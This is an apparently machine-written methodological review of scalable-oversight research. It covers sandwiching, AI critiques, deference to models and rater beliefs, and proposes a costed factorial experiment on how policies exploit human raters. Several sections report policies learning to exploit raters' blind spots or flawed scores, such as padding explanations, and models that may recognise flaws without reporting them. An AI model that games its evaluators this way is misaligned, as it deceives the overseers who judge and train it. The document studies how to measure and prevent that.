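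In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the design and ran a first experiment with two simplifications. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and published answers replaced the experts. These changes made the experiment much cheaper, but they also meant that it compared people's answers instead of the two trained models Cotra had wanted to compare.

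The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Every question had four choices, so random guessing would get 25% right. The table shows accuracy for individuals and for the group's combined answer, which gave more weight to confident votes.

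| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, individually | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, individually | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either people alone or the model alone. In the combined figures, the model's help closed half the gap between participants and experts on the exam questions (12 of 24 points) and 83% of the gap on the stories (36 of 43.5 points).

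These gains come from only four people per task. Each group originally had five, but one person in each scored far higher than the rest without help, with 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. The researchers excluded these two because they were at least as capable as the model. This is reasonable in a sandwiching experiment, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show them on a task beyond human ability.

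The model's help raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident on average. Some accepted plausible false claims from the model because they knew too little to check them.

### Expertise

A sandwiching experiment includes two levels of expertise but uses the experts only to check the results. It becomes a dose-response experiment if raters at several levels judge the same outputs. First-year students, working programmers and specialists could all review the same thousand programs, and the experimenter would compare their false-positive rates. The experimenter could also vary raters' time and AI assistance this way. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*,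 mention short time limits and hiring non-experts as ways to create an ability gap between raters and the people who check them.

Differences between participants in the same study give some idea of how much expertise helps. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had freelancers each answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants spent about 20 minutes researching it online. In the main study, 106 participants first saw an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its answers were correct 75% of the time. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer.

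The ten averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Their standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among those who saw only GPT-4's answer before their research. Two of the ten outscored all 106 participants in the main study. If the AI answer had no effect, the chance that the top two scorers would both be from the group of ten is below 1%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it looks as though seeing the AI answer moved everyone's scores towards 75%, which helped the weakest participants and removed the best ones' advantage. If so, differences in raters' ability may matter less once they have seen a confident answer from the model.

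In the main study, participants who reported a medical, legal or constructed-language background did not assign significantly higher probabilities to the correct answers. This is a weak test of expertise because the analysis measured the effect of a medical background across all the questions, including those on law and Lojban.

Experienced programmers can miss many bugs that language models catch. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers to review code containing planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review, but language models still caught many more of the bugs. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made too few comments, then because they lacked specialised knowledge, such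 as how a particular library works, and then because some bugs were difficult to find. If they are right, more thorough reviewing might help more than greater expertise.

McAleese and colleagues concluded in 2024 that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help. Hubinger wrote more than a year later that people could in principle oversee everything in a transcript. The two claims are compatible, because what typical contractors do in an hour is far less than what people could do in principle. What contractors do matters more for feedback training, because they supply the ratings.

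### Time

Many studies impose a time limit, but they can measure its effect only if the same kind of rater also works under a different limit. Bowman and colleagues' study used a fixed limit of five minutes and Wen and colleagues' used one of three minutes, so neither measured the effect of the limit.

Separate studies of QuALITY suggest that time matters a great deal. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers with 45 seconds' access to the story could not answer reliably. Their own participants' combined answers were 50% correct after five minutes, compared with about 94% for people with no time limit. But the studies used different people and questions. A limit also affects some people more than others, since the excluded participant, apparently a very fast reader, scored 89% in five minutes.

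Recchia and colleagues come closer to varying time for the same person. Their participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after researching online. In the group that received no further help, the research roughly doubled the odds participants assigned to the correct answer. But when GPT-4 was wrong, participants also became more confident in its wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants looked up several of the AI's claims, found that some were true, and became more confident in its conclusion even though it did not follow.

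More time therefore helped overall, mainly because most of the answers were right. The wrong answers matter more for feedback training, since a policy can exploit only the errors that raters accept. The extra time also came with internet access and a prior view from the AI, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

People may not use extra time when it is offered. In a second wave, Recchia and colleagues told participants that they could spend more than 20 minutes on a question and paid them $15 for each correct answer. Few took longer, and accuracy was about the same as before. Participants still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research.

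### AI critiques

Researchers have studied critiques more directly than any other kind of help. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to point out flaws in summaries that answered questions about a text. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could, with no time limit, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model.

To check whether people were finding real flaws, the researchers had other workers write summaries with one deliberate, hard-to-detect error. In one story soldiers took away a girl's father, but the summary said they took her mother. People found the deliberate error 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, each with a margin of about 5 points. People with critiques didn't simply accept every suggestion, since the workers who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the flaws they reported valid, compared with 73% for people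 without critiques.

An earlier test by the same researchers varied the amount of help.

| Critiques shown | Flaws reported per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.3 |

This is a dose-response result with human raters. The first four critiques added 0.32 reported flaws and the next four added 0.25, so doubling the number of critiques nearly doubled the effect, and raters took no extra time. However, raters could add a critique to their list with one click, so those who saw more critiques had more to add. The table also counts all reported flaws, valid or not, and many were probably minor.

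Saunders and colleagues had less success when raters chose the better of two answers, the usual way to collect data for a reward model. They used the majority view of five unassisted people as the correct verdict. Human-written critiques significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The model found real flaws, but they may often have been too minor to decide which answer was better.

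Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a much stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described them, then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bugs were, they could more easily tell which critiques had found them. The researchers then trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF, so the model meant to help human raters had itself learned from human approval.

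In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass. A reviewer who tries a few ordinary paths would see the function work and have no reason to suspect a problem.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They did not find more problems than CriticGPT did by itself, but they removed some of its false or trivial complaints. They mainly filtered the model's comments, often keeping or deleting them and seldom adding new ones. Their reviews still contained more invented bugs than reviews by unaided contractors.

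Invented bugs matter because they can lead raters to reject correct programs, which also harms training. The rater in the *Rate or Fate?* example accepted 30% of wrong programs and rejected 10% of correct ones. If a critic lowered the first rate to 15% but raised the second to 25%, J would stay at 0.6, so correct programs would have the same advantage over wrong ones as before. McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of reviews, not final verdicts, so their results don't show how J changed.

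They also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped raters, because CriticGPT had already selected answers that were more likely to be bad. There were also no gold labels to check the critiques against, so some raters may have agreed with false complaints.

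Optimists hope that such help will improve as fast as the policies that people have to judge. Saunders and colleagues found some support for this. People found it harder to criticise the summaries of larger models, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than this difficulty grew. The researchers also found no clear sign that the gap between a model's ability to detect a bad answer and its ability to explain what was wrong shrank with size. Larger models may therefore still recognise flaws that they do not point out to people.

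### When people defer to the model

To improve on a model's answers, a person has to know which ones to overrule. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a first study by having 192 people each answer four two-choice questions after chatting with an OpenAI model. Participants knew that the model was usually right. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. Copying the model's initial answers would have given 75%. Participants reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, so they failed to overturn 62% of its wrong answers. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. J is therefore about 0.2 (0.82 − 0.62). If these rates held throughout training, right answers would still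 earn more reward than wrong ones, but only slightly more.

Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer by itself during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the finding holds, arguments for both sides reduce the kind of error that a policy can exploit, and measuring only overall accuracy would miss this benefit.

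In the study with online research, half of the 106 participants received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. For a question about translating "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, one suggestion was to check which of two words means "cry". Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them (72% and 74% in the first wave of participants). Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful, so participants may have wasted research time on the rest.

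These results seem to contradict the large gains that Bowman and colleagues found. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and suggest that participants answered the exam questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. Participants who exchanged at most one message with the model were more likely to be right than those who had longer conversations. This alone is weak evidence, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations.

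A rough calculation shows that the explanation could work, though. Suppose participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four choices, and knew a share k of the answers. Their unaided score was 57.2%, so

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, which gives k = 0.43.

With simple prompting, the model also scored 57.2%. If participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest, their expected score would be

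0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76,

compared with the 75.4% they achieved. The calculation assumes that people know when they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't. For the stories, the same method predicts 72%, but participants scored 77%. They seem to have added something there, perhaps because they asked the model for quotations and then looked for these in the text.

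The strategy works only while the capability gap is small enough that people know things the model doesn't. Once the model can answer everything the participants can, copying it on the remaining questions gives the same score as copying it on all of them.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This looks like an effect of the capability gap, but it does not show that people judge worse with help than without it, because a combination can do worse than the AI and still do better than the unaided person.

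Experimenters can vary the strength of the persuading model in debate and consultancy. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges did better when they heard a debate between two sides than when they heard a single consultant, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. In debates, by contrast, McAleese and colleagues note that judges were more accurate when the models were more persuasive.

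With a lone consultant, then, the same judge did worse as the consultant became more capable, much as the pessimists predict. But the experimenters assigned the consultant's side, whereas a policy in ordinary training chooses its own answer. Optimists expect b to be negative mainly because a stronger policy may choose the right answer more often. Consultancy with assigned sides removes that advantage and measures the effect of persuasiveness without it.

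### Beliefs about the model's ability

Raters' verdicts can also change even when the outputs and the raters' skills stay the same. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) gave people different impressions of an agent's capabilities and found that this significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

Such a change can be rational. A rater might compare two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a longer one away from it. The short route is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a mediocre one. A rater who overestimates the car's driving ability will prefer the short route, and training will teach a mediocre driver to take it.

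The researchers give a simple formal example. A safe action is worth 0. A risky action leads to a second choice, where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. If the trained agent makes the losing choice with probability p, the risky action is worth

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p.

A rater who believes that p is 0.1 values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. If p is really 0.7, the action is worth −4 and the preference does harm. The best belief for a rater is therefore one that matches what the agent will be able to do after training, and that ability may be far from perfect. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with noise-free preferences, a rater who misjudges the value of a single action by δ causes the trained policy to lose at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the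 error.

A model's reputation complicates any experiment that varies human raters. In E = a + bP − cR, the policy's ability (P) and the rater's (R) are separate quantities, but reputation can link them. If people become more lenient because they have heard that a new model is excellent, their effective ability as raters falls as the policy improves, even though they know as much as before. Experimenters who compare policies should therefore hide which one produced each output, as Wen and colleagues did. Those who compare raters should give them all the same description of the model.

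### Better verdicts and better training

Most of these experiments measure how people judge a fixed set of outputs, whereas in feedback training the outputs change as the policy learns from the verdicts. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the ideal test would train separate policies on ratings made with and without critiques, then compare the policies' code. Because of the cost, they instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also lacked the budget to repeat the whole process with critics that made more or fewer false complaints, which would have been a dose-response experiment with retraining.

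The assumption may not hold, because training can remove the signs that people rely on. Many of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study caught the model contradicting itself. In Wen and colleagues' study, training removed such contradictions from the policy's arguments. Raters who are good at spotting contradictions would therefore do well on an untrained policy's outputs but could lose much of their advantage during training. Recchia and colleagues make a similar point about future models that are consistent but wrong.

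Raters who get help can still miss a few errors, and the policy may then learn to make those. The exposure formula from Lyu and colleagues shows how. Suppose that a policy produces 256 answers per step, that 2% of them contain error A, and that 0.5% contain error B. Unaided raters accept 60% of answers with error A and 90% of those with error B. A critic that detects only error A lowers the first rate to 15% and leaves the second at 90%.

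| | Exposure of error A | Exposure of error B | Accepted errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.65% |
| With the critic | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.75% |

In a test on fixed outputs, the critic more than halves the number of accepted errors. In training, the policy should exploit error B instead of error A. If onset is inversely proportional to exposure, as it roughly was for Lyu and colleagues, exploitation would start about 2.7 times later. But raters accept error B more readily than they ever accepted error A, so the plateau could be just as high or higher. Lyu and colleagues studied AI judges, so the numbers may not carry over to people, but the policy would have the same incentive to switch errors.

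A shared critic could make this worse. Raters who work independently miss different errors, but if they all read the same critic's comments, they are more likely to miss the same ones, and a policy can learn to reproduce those errors. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. In their study, CriticGPT and ChatGPT also started from the same underlying model, so CriticGPT may have tended to overlook the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT made.

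Tests on fixed outputs can also underestimate how much assistance helps, because in the debate experiment with an AI judge, only critics trained alongside the policy produced a gain.

Saunders and colleagues went a small step beyond fixed outputs by optimizing answers against an AI-assisted human rater, without any training. They had a model write several answers to a question and a critique of each, asked people how valid and serious the critiques were, and used their ratings to pick the best answer. The best of four answers was consistently better than the best of two, but the best of eight was possibly worse than the best of four. That would be an early sign of overoptimization, although the results were noisy and the final quality ratings also came from people. It would also have appeared after very little optimization, since choosing the best of eight answers produces a KL divergence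 of only 1.2 by the formula that Gao and colleagues used.

Dandekar and colleagues retrained policies at several levels of rater error, but with simulated raters. They varied how far the raters' beliefs about the agent were from the ideal, and the policies usually performed best when the beliefs were closest to it. This supports a positive c for one kind of error, where raters follow a known formula. Real people's errors are less regular and may change as the policy does.

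Recchia and colleagues tried to pass on the skill of good human judges by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best unaided participants had researched their questions. These two had outscored everyone who saw the AI's answers. The fine-tuned model could imitate their research, but this did not help GPT-4o answer new questions more accurately than when the researchers simply asked it. However, 72 examples are very few, and imitating a judge's research differs from training on the judge's verdicts.

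## Why the slope is hard to measure and how a full experiment would be built

None of the studies described so far trained new policies on ratings from people at several levels of ability. Such an experiment would be expensive, and a simple version could easily give the wrong slope, because the labels, policies and raters can all vary in ways unrelated to the capability gap. Researchers have found partial remedies for most of these problems, usually in experiments where the rater is a program or an AI judge.

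### Gold labels for tasks that are hard to check

Reliable gold labels exist mostly for tasks where answers are easy to check. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because it has gold labels, but noted that developers with such labels would train on them directly and not need a judge. The slope on these tasks may differ from the slope on open-ended research or long reports, where raters have more trouble.

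One partial solution is a task that a computer can check exactly but a reader cannot easily judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds one from access rules, small programs that allow or block an action based on features such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so the researchers could run the rules on all of them to find which features mattered.

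They then trained policies with about 4 billion parameters on flawed versions of this exact score. One version gave full marks to any list of features that was enough to determine the decision, even if the list also included irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its lists, and by the end of training the flawed score had reached 0.94 while the exact score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67.

Human raters would probably also struggle to fault a padded explanation in a few minutes, so a similar task could work for them. But access rules are a narrow subject, and the size of the harm did not replicate when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, software and random seeds. Training on the flawed score still did worse than training on the exact one in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. An experiment on one task may therefore get the sign of b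 right but find a value that holds only for its own training recipe.

Gold labels can also be wrong more often for some policies than for others. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on short Python problems and rewarded programs that passed each problem's original tests (about three). The gold label came from roughly a hundred extra tests per problem. For the first model, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all of them under written rules and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

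For the other two models, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%, though Zhang checked the 63% figure least thoroughly. Trusting the extra tests would have roughly doubled the error count and inflated it more for some models than for others.

Experts' mistakes have the opposite effect. An error that both the raters and the experts miss counts as a correct answer, and strong policies probably make more such errors. Two panels of experts working separately can roughly estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first panel finds 80 errors in a set of programs, the second finds 70, and 56 are on both lists. The second panel found 70% of the first panel's errors (56/80). If it also found 70% of all errors, there are 100 in total. The panels found 94 between them, so both missed 6.

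This calculation assumes that the second panel is no more likely to miss an error the first panel missed than any other error. Training favours errors that are hard to see, so the true number is probably higher than 6. Experimenters can also plant errors in some programs to measure how many the experts miss, but planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a policy learns to make.

If errors are concentrated in a small share of cases, experts may also see too few of them. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a theoretical working paper without experimental results, models raters who are biased only on a share α of cases. Even with a way to recognise those cases, the number of cases needed can be as high as

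ln(γ/η)/(2αε²),

where ε is the strength of the bias and γ/η is the factor by which the developers want to reduce the resulting loss. With ε = 0.1 and a tenfold reduction, the formula gives about 1,150 cases if a tenth of them are hard and 11,500 if a hundredth are. Sending experts the cases that raters disagree about would save much of this effort. It would not find the errors that every rater accepts.

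### Policies that differ only in ability

Released models differ in their data and training. Experimenters can avoid most of these differences by using several sizes from one family and giving each the same preparatory training. Even then, a larger model may differ from a smaller one in more than task ability, for example in how varied its answers are.

Experimenters could also raise a model's ability without changing its size, by taking two copies of the same model and training one of them further on correct answers. If both the larger model and the further-trained copy exploit raters more, ability is a likely explanation. If only the larger model does, something else about size may be responsible. This check is useful because different ways of strengthening an agent had different effects in the early simulator experiments.

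Training runs with the same number of steps can also undergo different amounts of optimization. In the first stage of Wang's study, the answer to his main question depended on which one he measured. When he measured onset in steps, the results favored the judge account. When he measured it in KL divergence, both the policy and the judge seemed to matter. He then chose steps as his unit before starting the second stage. His most important comparison later gave the same result in both units. Exploitation of the weaker judge began at a KL divergence of 5.0 to 7.3, compared with 13.5 to 15.8 for the stronger one.

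Comparing policies at equal KL divergence is also biased, because a larger policy can raise its reward while moving less far from its starting point. The safest course is to save each policy at several points during training and compare policies both after equal numbers of steps and at equal divergence. A conclusion is weak if it holds under only one of these comparisons.

The capability gap also changes during training, as it did when Kenton and colleagues' policy overtook its judge. Sorting the saved policies by their current gap would be misleading, because training affects both the gap and the exploitation. The experimenters should therefore base the main comparison on the policy sizes they assigned at the start. They should still measure the gap at every saved point to check that the larger policy was further ahead.

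### Raters who learn

Raters get better with practice, which can look like an effect of the experiment. If the same raters judge the small policy in the first week and the large one in the second, their added skill may hide an increase in exploitation. Wen and colleagues made sure no evaluator saw the same question twice, since a second look might improve the verdict.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of AI help for people who check facts, divided its online raters into ten groups, one per condition, so that nobody took part in two. One condition repeated an earlier test without AI help, in case raters had improved with practice or their performance varied with the time of day or week. An experiment on feedback training should likewise run all its conditions at the same time and use new raters for each.

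Random assignment solves the problem for time limits and AI assistance, but only partly for expertise, because experimenters can't assign someone ten years of programming experience. If they compare professionals with students instead, the professionals may also be more careful or more used to reading other people's code. The experimenters could isolate the effect of knowledge by giving a programming course to a randomly chosen half of the students, but the difference in skill would be much smaller.

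In practice, developers also collect new ratings as a policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, which raises the rater's effective ability during training. To keep this from affecting the estimate, the experimenters should train each reward model once and then leave it unchanged. They could add a few runs with retraining on a fixed schedule to see whether the slope persists under more realistic conditions.

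### Ceilings and breaks in the slope

A comparison can show no difference because the scores had no room to change. On held-out problems, Zhang compared policies trained on the original tests with policies trained on the extra ones. Where the original tests let through a moderate share of wrong programs, the policies trained on the extra tests ended 2.8 percentage points ahead. On the problems with the weakest tests, where one might expect the largest difference, there was none. The starting model could not solve 17 of those 20 problems at all, so neither kind of training had much to improve or damage.

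When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the decision and ignored the reasons, the reward itself hit a ceiling. Every answer soon earned full marks, and the policy received no training signal in 137 of 150 steps. A pilot can prevent both problems if the experimenters use it to choose tasks that every policy solves sometimes but not always, and on which raters initially accept perhaps 20% to 50% of wrong answers.

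A smooth slope may also break beyond the tested range, as it did in the traffic simulator. Noticing a bend takes at least three policy sizes. If exploitation is 20 points for the smallest policy and 40 for the largest, a straight line would put a policy midway between them in ability at 30, and a result of 21 would suggest a threshold. Three sizes can't rule out a break above the largest, so the experimenters can only predict the result for a larger model, publish the prediction, and test it.

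The length of training poses the same problem, since a loophole may take longer to develop than the experiment lasts. Zhang found no growth over 400 steps in the share of rewarded programs that were wrong, so he repeated the experiment with two of the models for 800 steps and again found none. He also calculated how much growth he could have missed. For one model, he had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. For the other, he had a 63% chance of missing a total rise of about four points. The first result is therefore good evidence of no substantial growth over 800 steps, but the second is weak evidence.

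### An illustrative experiment

The following design is an illustration, and a pilot would have to check its levels and thresholds. The model writes short programs, and raters decide whether each one is correct.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Policy | 2, 8 or 32 billion parameters, from one family |
| Rater's expertise | First-year student or professional programmer |
| Time per program | 5 or 15 minutes |
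| Assistance | None, or comments from an AI critic |

Combining every level of each factor with every level of the others gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cells. In this factorial design, each cell provides information about all four factors. The professionals and the students both judge programs from all three policies, so the experimenters can estimate the effects of policy and rater from the same data.

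The smallest policy should be worse at the task than the students. The largest should be better than the students but worse than the specialists who supply the gold label, as in sandwiching. Otherwise the experiment would again cover only one side of the gap. The AI critic should be the same model in every cell. If each policy supplied its own critic, assistance would improve with policy size, and nobody could separate the effect of better assistance from the effect of a larger policy. Optimists hope for that improvement, but testing it requires extra cells where the critic varies and the policy does not.

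The experiment has two versions. In the cheaper one, raters judge existing programs from the three policies before any feedback training. This measures how often each group accepts errors at the start and whether a stronger policy's errors are harder to spot. In the decisive one, the experimenters train a new policy on each group's ratings and measure how much more often raters accept its errors afterwards. Only this second version measures evaluator exploitation, but the first has to come before it because it supplies the starting rates and shows whether the factors have the intended effect.

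### What the cheap version would cost

Suppose raters in one cell accept 40% of wrong programs and raters in another accept 30%. The experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the judgments were independent, the number of wrong programs needed in each cell would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)/0.1² ≈ 353.

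The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket reflects the random variation in the two acceptance rates, and 0.1 is the difference between them. Because the difference is squared, distinguishing 35% from 30% would take about four times as many programs.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people are more lenient than others. If each rater judges 25 wrong programs and the correlation between one rater's verdicts is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of

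1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2,

which gives about 777 wrong programs per cell, or 31 to 32 raters. Even a weak correlation therefore more than doubles the work. Using more raters for fewer programs each would help. With ten programs per rater, the factor is 1.45 and the number falls to 512, but the experimenters would have to recruit and train 51 or 52 people per cell.

The two time limits average ten minutes. Across 24 cells, the judging takes

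24 × 777 × 10/60 ≈ 3,100 hours,

compared with 150 hours in Wen and colleagues' study. This counts only wrong programs. Raters also have to see correct ones, because otherwise they would learn to reject everything. With equal numbers of each, the total is about 6,200 hours.

The experimenters need this many judgments only to compare individual cells, for example to learn whether a critic helps students who have five minutes to judge the largest policy. They can combine cells to answer broader questions. Comparing students with professionals uses twelve cells on each side, so 65 wrong programs per cell would be enough. Comparing the largest and smallest policies uses eight cells on each side and needs about 97 wrong programs per cell. With 97 per cell, the whole experiment takes under 400 hours, or about 780 if it includes an equal number of correct programs.

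The calculation that needs less data works if each factor has about the same effect at every level of the others. If a critic helps only students, or a stronger policy misleads only people in a hurry, the averages hide the most important result. A sensible plan would start with about 100 wrong programs per cell, then add more to the cells that matter most, using a rule written in advance.

Every rater group should judge the same programs from a given policy, so that differences between the groups cannot come from some groups receiving easier programs. The experimenters should compare policies using programs written for the same problems, although the policies will make different mistakes on them.

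### The decisive version

Retraining adds four steps to each cell. First, raters judge the starting policy's programs. Second, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts. Third, a new copy of the policy trains against that reward model. Finally, new raters from the same group judge the trained policy's programs, and the gold label shows which of their verdicts are right.

The last step shows whether the policy has exploited only the reward model or the raters as well. If it has exploited the raters, the new raters' approval also rises, but correctness does not keep up.

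The first step takes the most rater time. In the early experiments on overoptimization, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If a run needs 2,000 judgments of ten minutes each, it takes 333 hours of rating. With three runs per cell, the experiment has 72 runs and needs 24,000 hours of rating, not counting the time to judge the results. The experimenters should also train each size of policy on the gold label, which requires no raters, to show that the training can teach the task.

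A smaller version could keep the three policies but compare only two kinds of rater: students with five minutes and no help, and professionals with fifteen minutes and a critic. With four runs for each of the six pairings, it would take 24 runs and 8,000 hours. It would still test whether a stronger policy exploits the same raters more, which existing studies with people leave open, but it could not show whether expertise, time or assistance caused a difference between the two kinds of rater.

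### Why more judgments cannot replace more training runs

Training runs with the same policy, rater and settings can end differently if their random seeds differ. In Wang's study, the larger policy reached his main threshold for exploiting the strongest judge at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs, and had not reached it after 150 steps in the fourth. The two policies that Arunkumar and colleagues trained on their exact score ended at 0.84 and 0.91. This difference of 0.07 between seeds was about half the average gain from training, which was 0.14.

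Judging more programs from one run gives a more precise measure of that run. It does not show what another run would have done. For k runs with m independent judgments each, the standard error of a cell's false-positive rate is

√(s²/k + p(1 − p)/(km)),

where p is the false-positive rate and s is the standard deviation between runs. The first term depends only on the number of runs. The table assumes that s is 8 percentage points and p is 40%.

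| Runs | Independent judgments per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 8.4 points |
| 1 | 3,530 | 8.0 points |
| 4 | 88 | 4.8 points |

Collecting ten times as many judgments barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original number over four runs nearly halves it. With one run in each of two cells, the standard error of the difference between them is more than 11 points even with unlimited judgments, so a true difference of 10 points would be smaller than the typical error.

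The number of runs also limits how strong a statistical result can be. Zhang treats the run as the unit of evidence, although each run produces many thousands of programs. With five matched pairs of runs, the strongest possible result is that all five differences are in the chosen direction. Chance alone would produce this with probability 1/2⁵ = 1/32, so the test he uses cannot give a p-value below 0.031. With three pairs, the limit is 0.125.

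Runs that share a component, such as a starting policy, are not fully independent. In Lyu and colleagues' dose-response design, the three doses of each planted pattern were 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0% of the policy's fine-tuning examples. In the 24 main runs on their four original judges, policies exploited nine patterns, mostly at the higher doses, but the test for an effect of dose gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. All 24 runs started from the same three fine-tuned policies, so they provided less evidence about dose than 24 independent runs would have.

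The same applies to ratings. If three runs train on one set of 2,000 judgments, they share any mistakes those raters happened to make. Sharing the set would save 16,000 of the 24,000 hours, but each cell's results would partly reflect one group of raters, so at least some runs should use ratings from new people.

### What to decide before the data arrive

With 24 cells, several measures of exploitation and a choice between training steps and KL divergence, an analyst could probably find some comparison to support any view. Preregistration limits this freedom because the experimenters publicly record their measures, comparisons and decision rules before they see the results.

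A study can still change after its plan is registered. Recchia and colleagues had planned for 70 participants in the first wave of their online-research study and 36 in the second. Only 67 finished the first wave, so they recruited 39 for the second. They also changed how they paid participants. Their registered plan did not include the group of ten who worked without an AI answer, which makes that group's results more tentative. The researchers disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account.

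*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) contains a useful checklist for a proposed experiment in which people work with AI advice. It would fix two main comparisons, a recruitment limit, an end date, the treatment of missing data, and the correction for multiple tests. It also calls for pilot-based simulations to show how often the planned analysis would reach the right answer. For studies of reward hacking, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers report the number of independent runs, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

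Checks on the equipment need planning too. Before training, Zhang required a small audit of the labels to succeed. The first audit was void because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on oddities in the tests, and the replacement failed when evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels. He concluded that the replacement's failure had been predictable, and adopted a rule that any future check must have at least an 80% chance of passing if the equipment works. For example, if labels are 98% accurate, which is good enough, a check that allows no errors in 20 labels passes only 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the time. A check that allows one error passes 94% of the time.

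Zhang's main comparison shows how to test for the absence of an effect. A result that is "not significant" may only mean that the experiment was too small, so before training he chose 1.5 percentage points as the largest loss of ability he would treat as unimportant. After 400 steps, the first model's policies trained on the weak tests were 0.2 points behind those trained on the extra tests, and the upper limit of the interval was 0.75. He could conclude that any loss was below 1.5 points, but not that it was zero.

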